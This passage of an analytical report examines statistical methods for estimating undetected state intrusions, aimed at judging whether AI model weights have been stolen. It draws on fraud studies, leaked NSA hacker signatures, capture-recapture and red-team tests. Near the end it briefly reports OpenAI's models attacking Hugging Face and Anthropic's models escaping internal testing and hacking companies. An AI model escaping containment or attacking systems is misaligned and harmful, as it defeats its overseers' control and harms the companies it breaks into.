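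Monitoring coverage is therefore a poor candidate. Monitoring tools often block intruders as well as finding them, and some espionage groups deliberately enter through equipment that the tools don't cover. *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (Leslie, Harang and colleagues, 2019) shows how hard it can be to separate intrusion from detection. Leslie and colleagues modelled the number of intrusions at 41 organisations that were clients of one security provider, counting only those that analysts had detected and confirmed. Violations of network security policy, which they took as a sign of careless users, consistently predicted intrusions. But the same provider recorded both, so closer monitoring of a client could raise both counts. They also warn that a client's past figures may be far too low if a less capable defender compiled them.

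How long a firm keeps its logs looks more promising. Logs don't block intrusions, and attackers usually can't see how long a firm stores them when choosing a target. But firms may start keeping logs longer after a breach, and those with the most valuable secrets may already do so. A better test would be a case where a software supplier lengthened the default storage period for all customers on the same day, for reasons unrelated to attacks. Even then, longer storage might mostly help detect criminals, because a top-tier actor can delete the logs. An analyst who applied the average effect to every tier would get *p*₅ wrong.

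Outside notification is a third possibility. Police who seize a hacker's server may find a list of victims and warn them, including firms that would never have noticed the intrusion. The analyst would have to compare firms that an agency's warning programme covers with firms that it doesn't, rather than warned firms with unwarned ones, because only a firm with an intrusion gets a warning. Agencies probably concentrate on the likeliest targets of foreign states, so coverage would be correlated with λ₅. A programme that reached one industry before another for purely administrative reasons would reduce this problem.

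Even if firms get the better logs or warnings by lottery, better detection this year may also mean fewer intrusions next year, because a firm that finds an intruder will try to close the way in. Restricting the comparison to intrusions that began before detection improved would help, if investigators can date them. Of the three candidates, a sudden change in default log storage seems the most credible, though mainly for estimating detection in the lower tiers.

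### Weights, frailties and copulas

Inverse-probability weighting counts each detected intrusion as 1/*p* intrusions, where *p* is its probability of detection, and needs no equation for the intrusion rate. A detected intrusion that had a 5% chance of detection counts as 20. If the expected number of intrusions is λ, the expected total is λ*p* × 1/*p* = λ, so the method is right on average if the probabilities are right.

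The weighted count is erratic when *p* is small. Its variance is λ/*p*, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 for the ten top-tier intrusions a year in the invented example. In any one year, the estimate has a 61% chance of being zero, a 30% chance of being 20 and a 9% chance of being 40 or more, so it never equals the true rate of 10. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to steady such estimates, but a cap of 10 here would halve the long-run average to 5. If some intruders have no chance of being detected, there are no records of them to weight.

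Frailty models deal with an unmeasured trait, such as skill, by giving each intruder a hidden multiplier *z*. In the earlier race between discovery and departure, a standard shared-frailty model multiplies both hazards by the same *z*. The detection probability is then

*p* = *zh*/(*zh* + *ze*) = *h*/(*h* + *e*),

which doesn't depend on *z*. Skilled and clumsy intruders would have races of different lengths but the same chance of detection, so this model rules out the bias that the analyst wants to correct.

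A more flexible version multiplies the departure hazard by *z*^γ instead. The quiet intruder from earlier had a 20% chance of detection. For a more skilled intruder with *z* = 0.5, the chance is still 20% if γ is 1. It falls to 11% if γ is 0, meaning skill affects only discovery, and to 6% if γ is −1, meaning skilled intruders also leave faster. Estimating γ requires records of intruders who left undiscovered, which the analyst doesn't have.

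Copula models join the two waiting times directly. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the chances that discovery and departure would each take longer than a given time, then

P(*Y*₁ > *t*₁, *Y*₂ > *t*₂) = *C*(*S*₁(*t*₁), *S*₂(*t*₂)),

and the copula *C* sets how strongly the two depend on each other. Suppose that within 90 days defenders discover 10% of intruders and another 70% leave undiscovered. If nobody had left, defenders would have discovered somewhere between 10% and 80% of them by then, depending on how detectable the leavers were. Independence with constant hazards gives 18%. Another copula gives another figure in that range, and, as Tsiatis's theorem implies, the data can't show which is right without further assumptions.

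### A hidden Markov model of malware reports

Harang and Kott (2017), in *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process*, analysed the timing of detections, and their keywords include "estimating undetected malware". They used reports of confirmed malware from five organisations' networks, with 51 to 916 reports per organisation.

The reports tended to come in bursts, and on three of the five networks their timing clearly did not fit a Poisson process. Harang and Kott suggest that analysts gradually learn to recognise a new kind of malware, then search current and stored records and find many infections at once.

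They represented this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state governs what the researcher can observe. Defenders are in either a normal state, when they mostly find familiar malware, or an excited state, just after they have learned to spot something new. Each state has its own rate of reports, and after every report defenders have a set chance of moving to the other state. The researchers used the gaps between reports to infer the rates and the chances of switching. On one network, reports arrived about seven times as fast in the excited state as in the normal one.

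The hidden variable in this model is the defenders' current state, not the number of infections they have missed. If analysts never learn to recognise a top-tier actor's tools, those tools never cause a burst, and the reports look the same whether the tools are on no machines or a hundred. Harang and Kott think the model gives a rough indication of how many of a network's intrusions are hard to detect, but acknowledge that it ignores differences in how infections spread undetected and in how easily analysts can find different kinds of malware. A burst does at least show that there were undetected infections in some earlier quiet months.

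### Extrapolating to the top tier

An analyst who can't measure *p*₅ might estimate it from the lower tiers. In the invented example, outside evidence shows that defenders find 80% of opportunists' intrusions and 40% of criminal groups'. The analyst gives the three tiers skill scores of 1, 2 and 3.

The logit model uses the odds of detection, which fall sixfold from 4 for opportunists to 2/3 for criminal groups. Another sixfold fall gives odds of 1/9 for top-tier actors, or *p*₅ = 0.10. Dividing the 0.5 known top-tier intrusions a year by 0.10 gives an estimate of 5 a year.

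The logit is one of several standard curves for probabilities. The probit uses the cumulative normal distribution. The complementary log-log treats detection as the result of a total hazard *H*, with *p* = 1 − exp(−*H*), and here divides *H* by 3.15 at each step. The log-log, its mirror image, applies the same kind of rule to the chance of escape.

| Curve | Extrapolated *p*₅ | Estimated top-tier intrusions a year (true value 10) |
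|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Logit | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Probit | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| Log-log | 0.023 | 21.5 |

All four estimates are within a factor of about three of the truth, while the 0.83 from the average correction was too low by a factor of twelve. But we can't use the known intrusions to choose among the four curves, because all of them fit equally well. Each curve has two coefficients and passes exactly through the two known probabilities, and λ₅ is then set to reproduce the 0.5 known cases. Theory isn't a safe guide either. The complementary log-log has a natural interpretation for discovery over a fixed period, but its estimate here is too low by a factor of three.

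The estimate depends on the skill scores as much as on the curve. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 place top-tier actors as far above criminals as criminals are above opportunists. RAND's level numbers for the three groups would be 2, 3 and 5, which makes the second gap twice the first. The logit then gives *p*₅ = 0.018 and an estimate of 27.5. Scoring skill by the logarithm of RAND's budget limits ($10,000, $1 million and $1 billion) makes the second gap one and a half times the first and gives an estimate of 11.5. That is close to the true value only by luck, because there is no reason to assume that a tenfold increase in budget always produces the same reduction in the odds of detection.

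Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the lower tiers. If the detection probability for criminals is really 0.35, the logit estimate with equal spacing becomes 7.4, and if it is 0.45, the estimate becomes 3.5. Errors can also cancel and make the result look very accurate. With the 1% mislabelling considered earlier, which raised the recorded top-tier count to 1.1, the logit estimate becomes 11.

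### Reporting the slope

Whether the model corrects the bias depends on what determines *b*. For criminal groups in this example, outside evidence gives a detection probability of 0.4, so every curve gives an estimate of 30 intrusions from the 12 known ones. For top-tier actors, the estimate varies more than sixfold depending on the curve. An analyst can check any such model by refitting it with a different curve or skill scale. If the estimate changes a great deal while the fit stays the same, the estimate reflects an assumption about *b*.

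The clearest way to report such a model is to show the estimate for a range of slopes. Let *b* now be the fall in the log odds of detection between criminal groups and top-tier actors. Criminals have odds of 1.5 to 1 against detection, so

λ₅ = known rate × (1 + 1.5e^*b*).

| *b* | Odds of detection, compared with criminals | *p*₅ | Estimated top-tier intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | 0.40 | 1.25 |
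| 1 | 2.7 times lower | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 1.79 | 6 times lower | 0.10 | 5 |
| 2.54 | 12.7 times lower | 0.05 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 times lower | 0.032 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 55 times lower | 0.012 | 41.4 |

The report should show uncertainty from chance separately from uncertainty about *b*. With five known top-tier intrusions in ten years, the 95% interval for the true number per year is about 1.6 to 12 if *b* is 1.79, and about 5 to 36 if *b* is 3. A single interval from the fitted model would usually include only the uncertainty from chance, so it would look far too precise.

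Using a single best guess for the slope, *b*, is also misleading, because the estimate rises exponentially with *b*. Someone who thinks slopes of 1 and 4 are equally likely might use the midpoint, 2.5, and report 9.6 intrusions a year, but the average of the estimates for 1 and 4 is 22. It is better to give both estimates and the reasons for each slope.

A developer can also work backwards from its decision. Suppose it would pay for stronger security if the average firm faced a top-tier intrusion more than once a century, or more than ten a year across the thousand firms. The decision then depends on whether a top-tier actor's odds of detection are more than about 13 times lower than a criminal group's. Experts can debate that question more usefully than the value of λ₅ itself, and tests can help answer it. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists detection controlled estimation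 alongside intensive study of a small sample and comparison of separate datasets. Either of the last two could supply evidence about *b* that the original counts lack.

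## What outside evidence can measure the intrusions that were missed?

Only evidence from outside the record of known intrusions can show how much harder top-tier actors are to detect than criminals. It can come from periods when people suddenly searched much harder, from a second list compiled by someone else, or from tests in which an organisation hires its own intruders and knows how many there were. All three can help measure how often defenders catch criminals, but for top-tier actors they mostly set an upper limit on the detection probability. They can therefore show that the record understates λ₅, but not by how much.

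### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States, collapsed soon after its client Enron, an energy company, fell into scandal in the autumn of 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this forced change as a natural experiment to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected.

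Andersen's former clients came under intense suspicion. Their new auditors did not want to miss a fraud that Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron. Most of these companies attracted the attention only because Andersen had been their auditor.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and were exposed between then and the end of 2003. Nobody foresaw Andersen's collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny can't have deterred anyone from starting these frauds.

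Let *F* mean that a company committed fraud. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and all of it came to light among the former Andersen clients, then the normal chance of detection is

P(caught | *F*) = P(*F* and caught, other companies) / P(*F* and caught, former Andersen clients).

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients, they would normally catch one fraud in three.

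The real ratio depended on the type of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, 0.47 for securities fraud alleged in class-action lawsuits, and 0.52 for cases that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Pooling the first two types, which a new auditor was most likely to find, gives the best estimate of 0.33 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45), or about two undetected frauds for each one detected. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because the parties settled the lawsuits without a court ruling on intent.

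The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups held up fairly well. On eight measures of fraud or its likelihood from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies.

The assumption that investigators found every fraud at former Andersen clients is less plausible. According to one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to a new firm. If investigators found only half of the frauds at these former clients, the normal chance of detection would be half of 0.33, or about 0.17. The Enron scandal probably also drew more scrutiny to companies that had never used Andersen, which would raise the ratio's numerator above its normal level. Both problems make the estimate too high, so 0.33 is an upper bound on the normal chance of detection.

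### Why the same ratio works badly for the top tier

Suppose a large cybersecurity provider collapsed, as Andersen did, and its clients' new providers searched every network thoroughly. Let *s*ₖ be the chance that this search finds an intrusion by tier *k*. The ratio of known intrusions per firm at other firms to known intrusions per firm at the searched firms would then be *p*ₖ/*s*ₖ. In this invented example, the search doubles the chance of detection for both tiers.

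| Intruders | Normal detection probability | Detection probability in the search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Top-tier actors | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

An analyst who assumed the search found everything would conclude that defenders normally detect half of all intrusions in each tier. That estimate is slightly too high for criminals and ten times too high for top-tier actors. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but the one for top-tier actors is almost useless, and the equal figures hide the difference between the tiers.

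Longer searches bring *s* close to 1 more easily for fraud than for top-tier intrusions. An auditor who keeps searching has a good chance of finding a false entry, because the company still has the accounts, but a security team can't find an intruder whose traces have expired.

The small number of cases is also a problem. In the invented population of a thousand firms with ten top-tier intrusions a year, 353 firms would suffer about 3.5 a year, and a search that detected 10% of them would find about one every three years. By comparison, the Andersen study had 168 corrected accounts, though only 21 frauds exposed by auditors.

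It also matters which firms get the extra attention. Krishnan and colleagues had earlier studied auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. Among large companies, the four remaining big accounting firms issued these warnings to 5.6% of former Andersen clients and 2.3% of others, but among small companies the figures were 6.2% and 14.5%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales think the pattern reversed because the big firms took on only the soundest of Andersen's small clients. A security provider that chose its new clients carefully could produce the same effect, and its thorough searches would then seem to show that few intrusions had been missed.

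A search of this kind could give a good estimate for opportunists and criminal groups (OC2 and OC3), who leave traces that a determined investigator can find. It might also detect some ordinary state operations (OC4). For top-tier state operations (OC5), it would give little more than a weak upper bound.

### Hunting for old intrusions

The closest equivalent to the Andersen scandal in cybersecurity is the exposure of a hacking group's tools. Once defenders know what to look for, anyone who has kept old files and logs can search them for signs of those tools, which security firms call a retrospective hunt. This adds scrutiny of a single group wherever it has been, whereas the Andersen scandal brought scrutiny of every kind of fraud at particular companies.

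One such hunt followed a leak in April 2017, when an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published files allegedly stolen from the Equation group, hackers with suspected ties to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The files included a script that checked a hacked computer for traces of other states' hackers. In 2018, Kaspersky researchers identified the group that the script's 27th check looked for and named it DarkUniverse. Kaspersky's report *DarkUniverse* says that the group operated from 2009 to 2017. The researchers found around 20 victims, including military organisations, in nine countries, but believed the true number was much greater.

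An Andersen ratio calculated from DarkUniverse would not be representative, because Kaspersky could discover the group in 2018 only if nobody had exposed it earlier. Groups that defenders catch in their first year don't become the subject of a hunt eight years later, so an average over groups like DarkUniverse would make detection look worse than it is. If nobody had linked any of the 20 victims to the group before the hunt, the ratio would be 0/20, which would suggest that defenders never detect such intruders. But some of the victims may have known about the intrusion under another name, since Kaspersky thought, with medium confidence, that DarkUniverse was connected to ItaDuke, a group known since 2013.

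We can turn a count of victims into a rate only if we know how many organisations the hunters searched. If they search 2,000 firms and find 20 victims, the rate appears to be 1%. But if only 500 of those firms had kept records from the right period, and all 20 victims were among them, the better estimate is 4%. Old records are often missing because intrusions like those involving BRICKSTORM can last far longer than firms keep their logs.

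A hunt can also change the activity it measures. Securelist suggests that the leak may have led DarkUniverse to stop. If so, the hunt could find what remained of its past operations but could not measure how often the same people broke in afterwards with new tools.

Hunts find higher-tier intruders than a general search does, because the hunters know exactly what to look for. A leak could even expose an OC5 operation. But each hunt gives only a minimum number of victims for one exposed group, and λ₅ also depends on the groups that nobody has exposed.

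### Counting what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of the same population to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Biologists use it to count animals, and human rights researchers use it to estimate deaths in war.

Suppose list A contains *n*_A intrusions, list B contains *n*_B, and *m* appear on both. List B therefore contains a share *m*/*n*_A of the intrusions on list A. If it contains the same share of all intrusions, the total is

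*N* = *n*_A*n*_B/*m*.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimator requires two independent lists of intrusions, meaning that being on one list does not change an intrusion's chance of being on the other.

When some intrusions are easier to detect than others, the lists are not independent, even if the people who compile them never speak to each other. In the next example, 60 of 100 intrusions are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each list has a 0.6 chance of including any given easy one and a 0.05 chance of including any given hard one.

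| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected on each list | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Expected on both lists | 21.6 | 0.1 | 21.7 |
| Expected on neither list | 9.6 | 36.1 | 45.7 |

The estimate is 38 × 38/21.7, or about 67, when the true number is 100. An intrusion on list A was probably easy to detect, so it is likely to be on list B too. The resulting overlap is so large that the lists seem nearly complete. Together they contain about 54 different intrusions, so the method accounts for about 12 of the 46 that both lists missed.

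For two lists with the same detection probabilities, the estimate is approximately

*N* / (1 + *V*/*p̄*²),

where *p̄* is the average detection probability and *V* is its variance across intrusions. The more the probabilities differ in proportion to their average, the lower the estimate. It is never too high in this situation, so it still gives a useful minimum.

If the analyst could tell the hard intrusions from the easy ones, they could estimate each group separately. For the hard ones, the expected values give the right answer, 2 × 2/0.1 = 40. But there is a 90% chance that the two lists share no hard intrusions, and the formula then requires dividing by zero. If they share one, each list will typically contain about three hard intrusions, and the estimate will be about nine.

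The estimate is instead too high when the lists tend to catch different kinds of intrusion. Suppose list B comes from an intelligence agency that finds hard intrusions with probability 0.6 and easy ones, which don't interest it, with probability 0.05. List A then has 38 intrusions and list B has 27, with only three on both, so the estimate is 342.

If list B includes every intrusion with the same probability, whatever the intruder's skill, the estimate is right even if list A is heavily biased. With a probability of 0.2, list B would have 20 intrusions, 7.6 of them also on list A, and the estimate would be 38 × 20/7.6 = 100, the correct total. A list from the attacker's side might come close to meeting this condition. If a defector brought out the records of a hacking unit, the share of its victims who had already found the intrusion would be a direct estimate of the probability that one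 of the unit's intrusions is detected. But the records would cover only one unit, and the units most worth knowing about are probably the best at keeping their records secret.

### How unequal capture limits the method

More elaborate models also have trouble estimating the number of missed cases. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, treat this as a biased sampling problem. If *f*(*p*) describes how common each detection probability *p* is in the whole population, the sample contains cases in proportion to *pf*(*p*). Cases with *p* close to zero almost never appear, however many there are. Several versions of *f* can therefore fit the sample equally well but imply very different numbers of hidden cases.

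They show that the trouble persists even for an analyst who somehow knows the value of *p* for every case in the sample. Such an analyst could count each case as 1/*p* cases, as in the weighting method for intrusions. The mean squared error of the resulting total is

*N*[E(1/*P*) − 1],

where E(1/*P*) is the average of 1/*p* over the whole population. If detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which sounds harmless, this average is infinite.

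Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating the "observable population", the number of cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds some threshold α, instead of the total. For that group the mean squared error can't exceed the group's size times (1/α − 1).

In the example with two similar lists, an easy intrusion has a 0.84 chance of being on at least one list, and a hard one has a chance of just under 0.10. If those individual probabilities are known, the typical error in estimating the total of 100 is about 20. With α at 0.5, the observable population is the 60 easy intrusions, and the typical error in estimating that number is only about 3. Johndrow and colleagues point out that the smaller estimate is often a better guide to the total too, because it varies much less. In this example it is a worse guide, because leaving out 40 intrusions adds more error than the lower variability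 removes.

This approach estimates only what the lists can support, but that isn't the quantity that matters for model weights. The cases below the threshold have the lowest detection probabilities, so any threshold high enough to give a precise estimate is likely to exclude OC5.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) try to weaken the independence assumption in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*. With *K* lists, a case can have 2ᴷ patterns of presence and absence, but cases on no list are unobserved. The usual log-linear model therefore has one more parameter than the data can determine, so analysts set the interaction among all *K* lists to zero.

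Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's assumption applies only to part of the population. In its simplest form, two of the lists have to be independent among cases that are on none of the other lists and share the same measured characteristics. Within each such group, if *n*₁₀ cases are only on the first list, *n*₀₁ only on the second and *n*₁₁ on both, the estimated number on no list is

*n*₁₀*n*₀₁/*n*₁₁.

The other lists help by removing some of the easy cases before the comparison. How much they help depends on how different they are. Adding a third list with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 to the invented example raises the estimate only from about 67 to about 68, because most of the cases in the overlap are still easy ones. Measured characteristics would help more if they included the intruder's skill, but nobody has measured skill for undetected intrusions.

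The paper also provides a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the answer changes if the assumption is wrong. For two lists, an analyst can multiply the formula's result by an odds ratio, ω, which is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if the same cases tend to be on both. In the two-list example, the estimate of missing intrusions is 12 if ω is 1, 24 if ω is 2 and the correct 46 if ω is 3.7. The analyst can't tell from the two lists which value is right, so they again have to argue for an assumption about how much detection depends on skill.

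### The NSA's list of other hackers

The script that led Kaspersky to DarkUniverse is a rare example of a second list that covers skilled state groups. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* traces it to an NSA team called Territorial Dispute. The NSA set up the team after hackers believed to be Chinese stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from American defence contractors in 2007. Its job was to detect such operations sooner, and it later also warned the NSA's own hackers when another state was already inside a computer they had entered, since the other state might steal their tools or draw attention to them.

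The leaked version, which probably dates from 2013, has 45 signatures, named only Sig1 to Sig45. Each is a short set of clues, such as file names, that point to one group or tool. For some signatures, the operator gets an instruction such as "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK".

Researchers at CrySyS Lab, a security laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, tried to match the signatures to publicly known groups by searching the web and their own collection of about 150 terabytes of malware. According to The Intercept, they could definitively identify only a handful of the groups but had plausible guesses for many others. SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices* names ten known groups or tools that the signatures appear to target, including APT28, Stuxnet and Dark Hotel, a group that may be South Korean. CrySyS could not link some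 signatures to anyone, and thought Sig32 might belong to an unknown group.

The capture-recapture estimate could change threefold depending on whether we count only definite matches or include plausible guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that security firms had publicly described 60 state groups. If ten of the NSA's 45 definitely match groups on that list, the estimated total is 45 × 60/10, or 270. If including plausible matches raises the overlap to thirty, the estimate falls to 90.

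Some of the guesses were wrong. Sig37 consists of a single file name, and CrySyS tentatively matched it to Iron Tiger, a group thought to be Chinese. Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020), a post on a security research blog, traced that match to a misleading comment on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The comment was about a file of jumbled data from an antivirus installer. The post instead linked the signature to a previously unidentified operation, which it named Nazar and dated mainly to 2010–2013. All the victims it reported were in Iran.

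The overlap would be an unreliable basis for an estimate even if every entry were matched perfectly, because the lists are not independent. The NSA team added its signature for Stuxnet in 2010, after the program had spread out of control and was on its way to public exposure. The team also included tools belonging to American allies, which the NSA could know about without detecting them. Adding cases that are already public makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low.

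Differences in where the NSA and security firms look have the opposite effect. The NSA saw what was on the machines it had hacked, in countries such as Iran, Russia and China, while security firms mostly see their customers' machines. The Nazar post suggests that this may be why the NSA knew about Nazar and Western researchers didn't. Groups that operate in only one of these places will rarely be on both lists, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimated total too high. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

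The lists also count groups and tools, whereas λ₅ counts intrusions, and a single signature could represent one victim or a thousand. A group that neither the NSA nor the security firms detected would be on neither list. The best groups are less likely to appear on either list, so they probably account for much of what is missing from both.

The list is better evidence of how late the public learns about hacking operations. The Intercept reports that the NSA may have been tracking some of Dark Hotel's tools in 2011, about three years before the security industry exposed them. If the list was complete by 2013, the public learned of DarkUniverse at least five years after the NSA did, and of Nazar at least seven years after. Someone had uploaded parts of Nazar to VirusTotal in February 2013, so researchers had access to the evidence all that time, but nobody recognised what it was.

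### The discovery of fast16

The same leak helped researchers identify a much older operation. In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, a program designed to sabotage engineering and physics software by introducing small, systematic errors into its results. The program was also designed to spread through a facility so that other computers there would give the same wrong answers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fast16's main parts carry creation dates in July and August 2005.

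Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that the Fast16 malware's targets included the simulation programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the nuclear weapons expert David Albright, who thinks the evidence points to Iran's weapons programme but can't exclude other countries. The article also says the United States, Israel or another ally probably made the malware.

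Somebody uploaded one of the program's files to VirusTotal in October 2016. Six months later the Shadow Brokers published a text file, separate from the 45 signatures, that listed software drivers NSA operators might encounter. One entry was "fast16". Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* notes that the entry carried the remark "nothing to see here". Both clues were then public for nine years before anyone connected them. SentinelOne found the uploaded file while looking for the earliest Windows malware to use the Lua programming language, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*.

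More than twenty years passed between the creation of fast16 and its public identification. Even two decades later, a count of state sabotage operations from 2005 based on public sources would have missed it. This is a serious problem for corrections based on reporting delays, which typically assume that the oldest incidents in the data have been completely reported.

Fast16 escaped public recognition until researchers identified it, but a victim may have detected it earlier. Whoever uploaded the file in 2016 may have been suspicious of it, and a government that found it in a weapons laboratory would have had good reason to keep quiet. A single case also can't give a rate. For every program like fast16 that researchers have identified, there might be none still hidden, or fifty. The clue that exposed fast16 came from a leak of intelligence files, so operations whose names never leak could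 take even longer to surface.

### Tests in which the truth is known

An organisation can avoid the problem of counting undetected intrusions by arranging the intrusions itself. In a red-team test, skilled testers break into an organisation with its leaders' permission, usually without most of its defenders knowing. Because the organisers know how many intrusions took place, they can estimate a detection probability directly from the share that the defenders detected.

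The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2023) described one such test in *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks*. The agency's team broke into a large critical infrastructure organisation and moved between several of its sites. The organisation had mature defences but never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

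A single undetected intrusion is weak evidence about a rate, however striking the result is for that one organisation. Even defenders who detected nine such teams in ten would occasionally miss one, so a useful estimate requires many tests. The next table assumes that defenders detect 5% of the testers, that *p*₅ is also 5%, and that there are 0.5 known top-tier intrusions a year among a thousand firms. It treats the 0.5 as exact.

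| Tests | Detected | 95% interval for the detection probability | Implied top-tier intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 24.9% | 2.0 to 395 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 4.4 to 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% | 6.6 to 16 |

More tests narrow the range for the true rate, which even unlimited data on known intrusions can't do. With 400 tests, the top of the range is about two and a half times the bottom. A group of AI developers or their insurers could reach that many tests only by pooling results over many years, and defences would change in the meantime.

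The larger difficulty is that testers are less capable than top-tier actors. A red team of ten people with a few months and a million dollars would match RAND's description of OC3, two levels below OC5, the top tier. Testers also have to obey the law and their contract, so they can't bribe an engineer's relatives or intercept a supplier's communications. Some testers make themselves more conspicuous towards the end of a test to find out what it takes for the defenders to notice.

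All this suggests that defenders detect testers more often than they would detect a top-tier actor. If so, the testers' detection probability, *p*_test, is an upper limit on *p*₅, and

λ₅ ≥ known rate / *p*_test.

If defenders detected a quarter of the testers, 0.5 known top-tier intrusions a year would imply at least 2 in total. A test result therefore raises the minimum for λ₅. It can't lower the maximum, because that requires a minimum for *p*₅, which a test against weaker opponents doesn't provide.

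Dividing the number of known intrusions by the detection rate from tests can overstate the minimum, because a test ends when the testers write their report, while real intrusions can still come to light years later. If victims detect 5% of top-tier intrusions themselves, as in the tests, and one in ten of the rest comes to light in some other way, the full detection probability is 14.5%. With 0.5 known intrusions a year, dividing by 0.05 gives a supposed minimum of 10 a year, although the true number is about 3.4. The analyst can avoid this error by counting only the known intrusions that victims detected themselves. There would be about 0.17 of those a year, and dividing by 0.05 gives the correct figure of about 3.4.

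Tests may also change how defenders behave. Defenders who expect a test may watch more closely than usual. If tests are frequent, they may dismiss a real alarm as part of a test, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. A developer could measure the second effect by recording how often its staff dismiss an alarm as a test before checking with the organisers.

Tests by a friendly government's hacking service would come closer to the top tier than tests by a commercial team, because the service has some of the tools and people it would use against a foreign target. It would probably hold back its rarest methods, since using them in a test would risk exposing them. The tests might reach OC4, one tier below the top. The analyst would then have a detection probability for that tier and would have less far to extrapolate.

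## What does a clean record say about an AI developer?

Outsiders who want to know whether a state has stolen a developer's model weights rarely have test results. Often they know only that nobody has reported a theft. If the detection probability for top-tier actors is around 5%, the absence of a report hardly lowers the chance that one of them has broken in.

### The public record to December 2026

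As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. The leak of Meta's model, by contrast, was public.

Hugging Face's staff noticed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. No state was behind these intrusions, so they provide little evidence of how often states break in or how often developers notice.

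El Español's *EEUU investiga si hackers vinculados a China piratearon* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the United States is investigating whether hackers linked to China used AI to break into several agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. Nobody has yet established how far the hackers got, and their access may have been shallow. China denies the accusations, and the Trump administration has played the incidents down as routine espionage. If the report is right, state hackers can get into organisations that have spent decades defending themselves against foreign spies, which is a reason to think they could get into an AI developer too, though it isn't evidence that they have.

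### What security level have developers reached?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter and security assessments, but the summary doesn't identify who made the assessments. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded. The claim is about how exposed the companies are and includes no allegation that anyone has stolen their weights.

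Even a developer that has fully reached SL3 has not prepared for a top-tier actor. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls for that level, aimed at stopping organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND thinks a developer could put the controls in place within six to twelve months.

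The gap between criminals and states can be large. When RAND (2024) announced its original study, it estimated, for example, that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. This was one of 38 methods of attack in the study, and a state that failed at one could try another. RAND also listed several urgent protections, such as keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems. It said that developers could adopt all of them within a year but that none was in wide use. If the Financial Times's sources are right, two and a half years later the two companies' security was still no higher than the level meant to stop criminals and insiders.

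### Copying a model through its outputs

Several developers have reported a different kind of copying, called distillation, which Just Security describes as training a "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher" model. Distillation is often legitimate, but a competitor can also do it without permission by sending a model many questions and training on the answers. The competitor does not need to enter the developer's network or access the model's weights.

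Developers do find such campaigns. Some became public in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September about disrupting another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes illicit distillation among seven kinds of harm the company dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

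Just Security also uses the phrase "industrial-scale theft", and a dataset of "AI thefts" could easily combine distillation with stolen weights. Its total would be of little use for estimating either. Every question in a distillation campaign passes through the developer's service, where staff can look for suspicious accounts and patterns, but someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers sends the developer nothing. A developer might therefore catch most distillation campaigns and still be very unlikely to notice a stolen copy.

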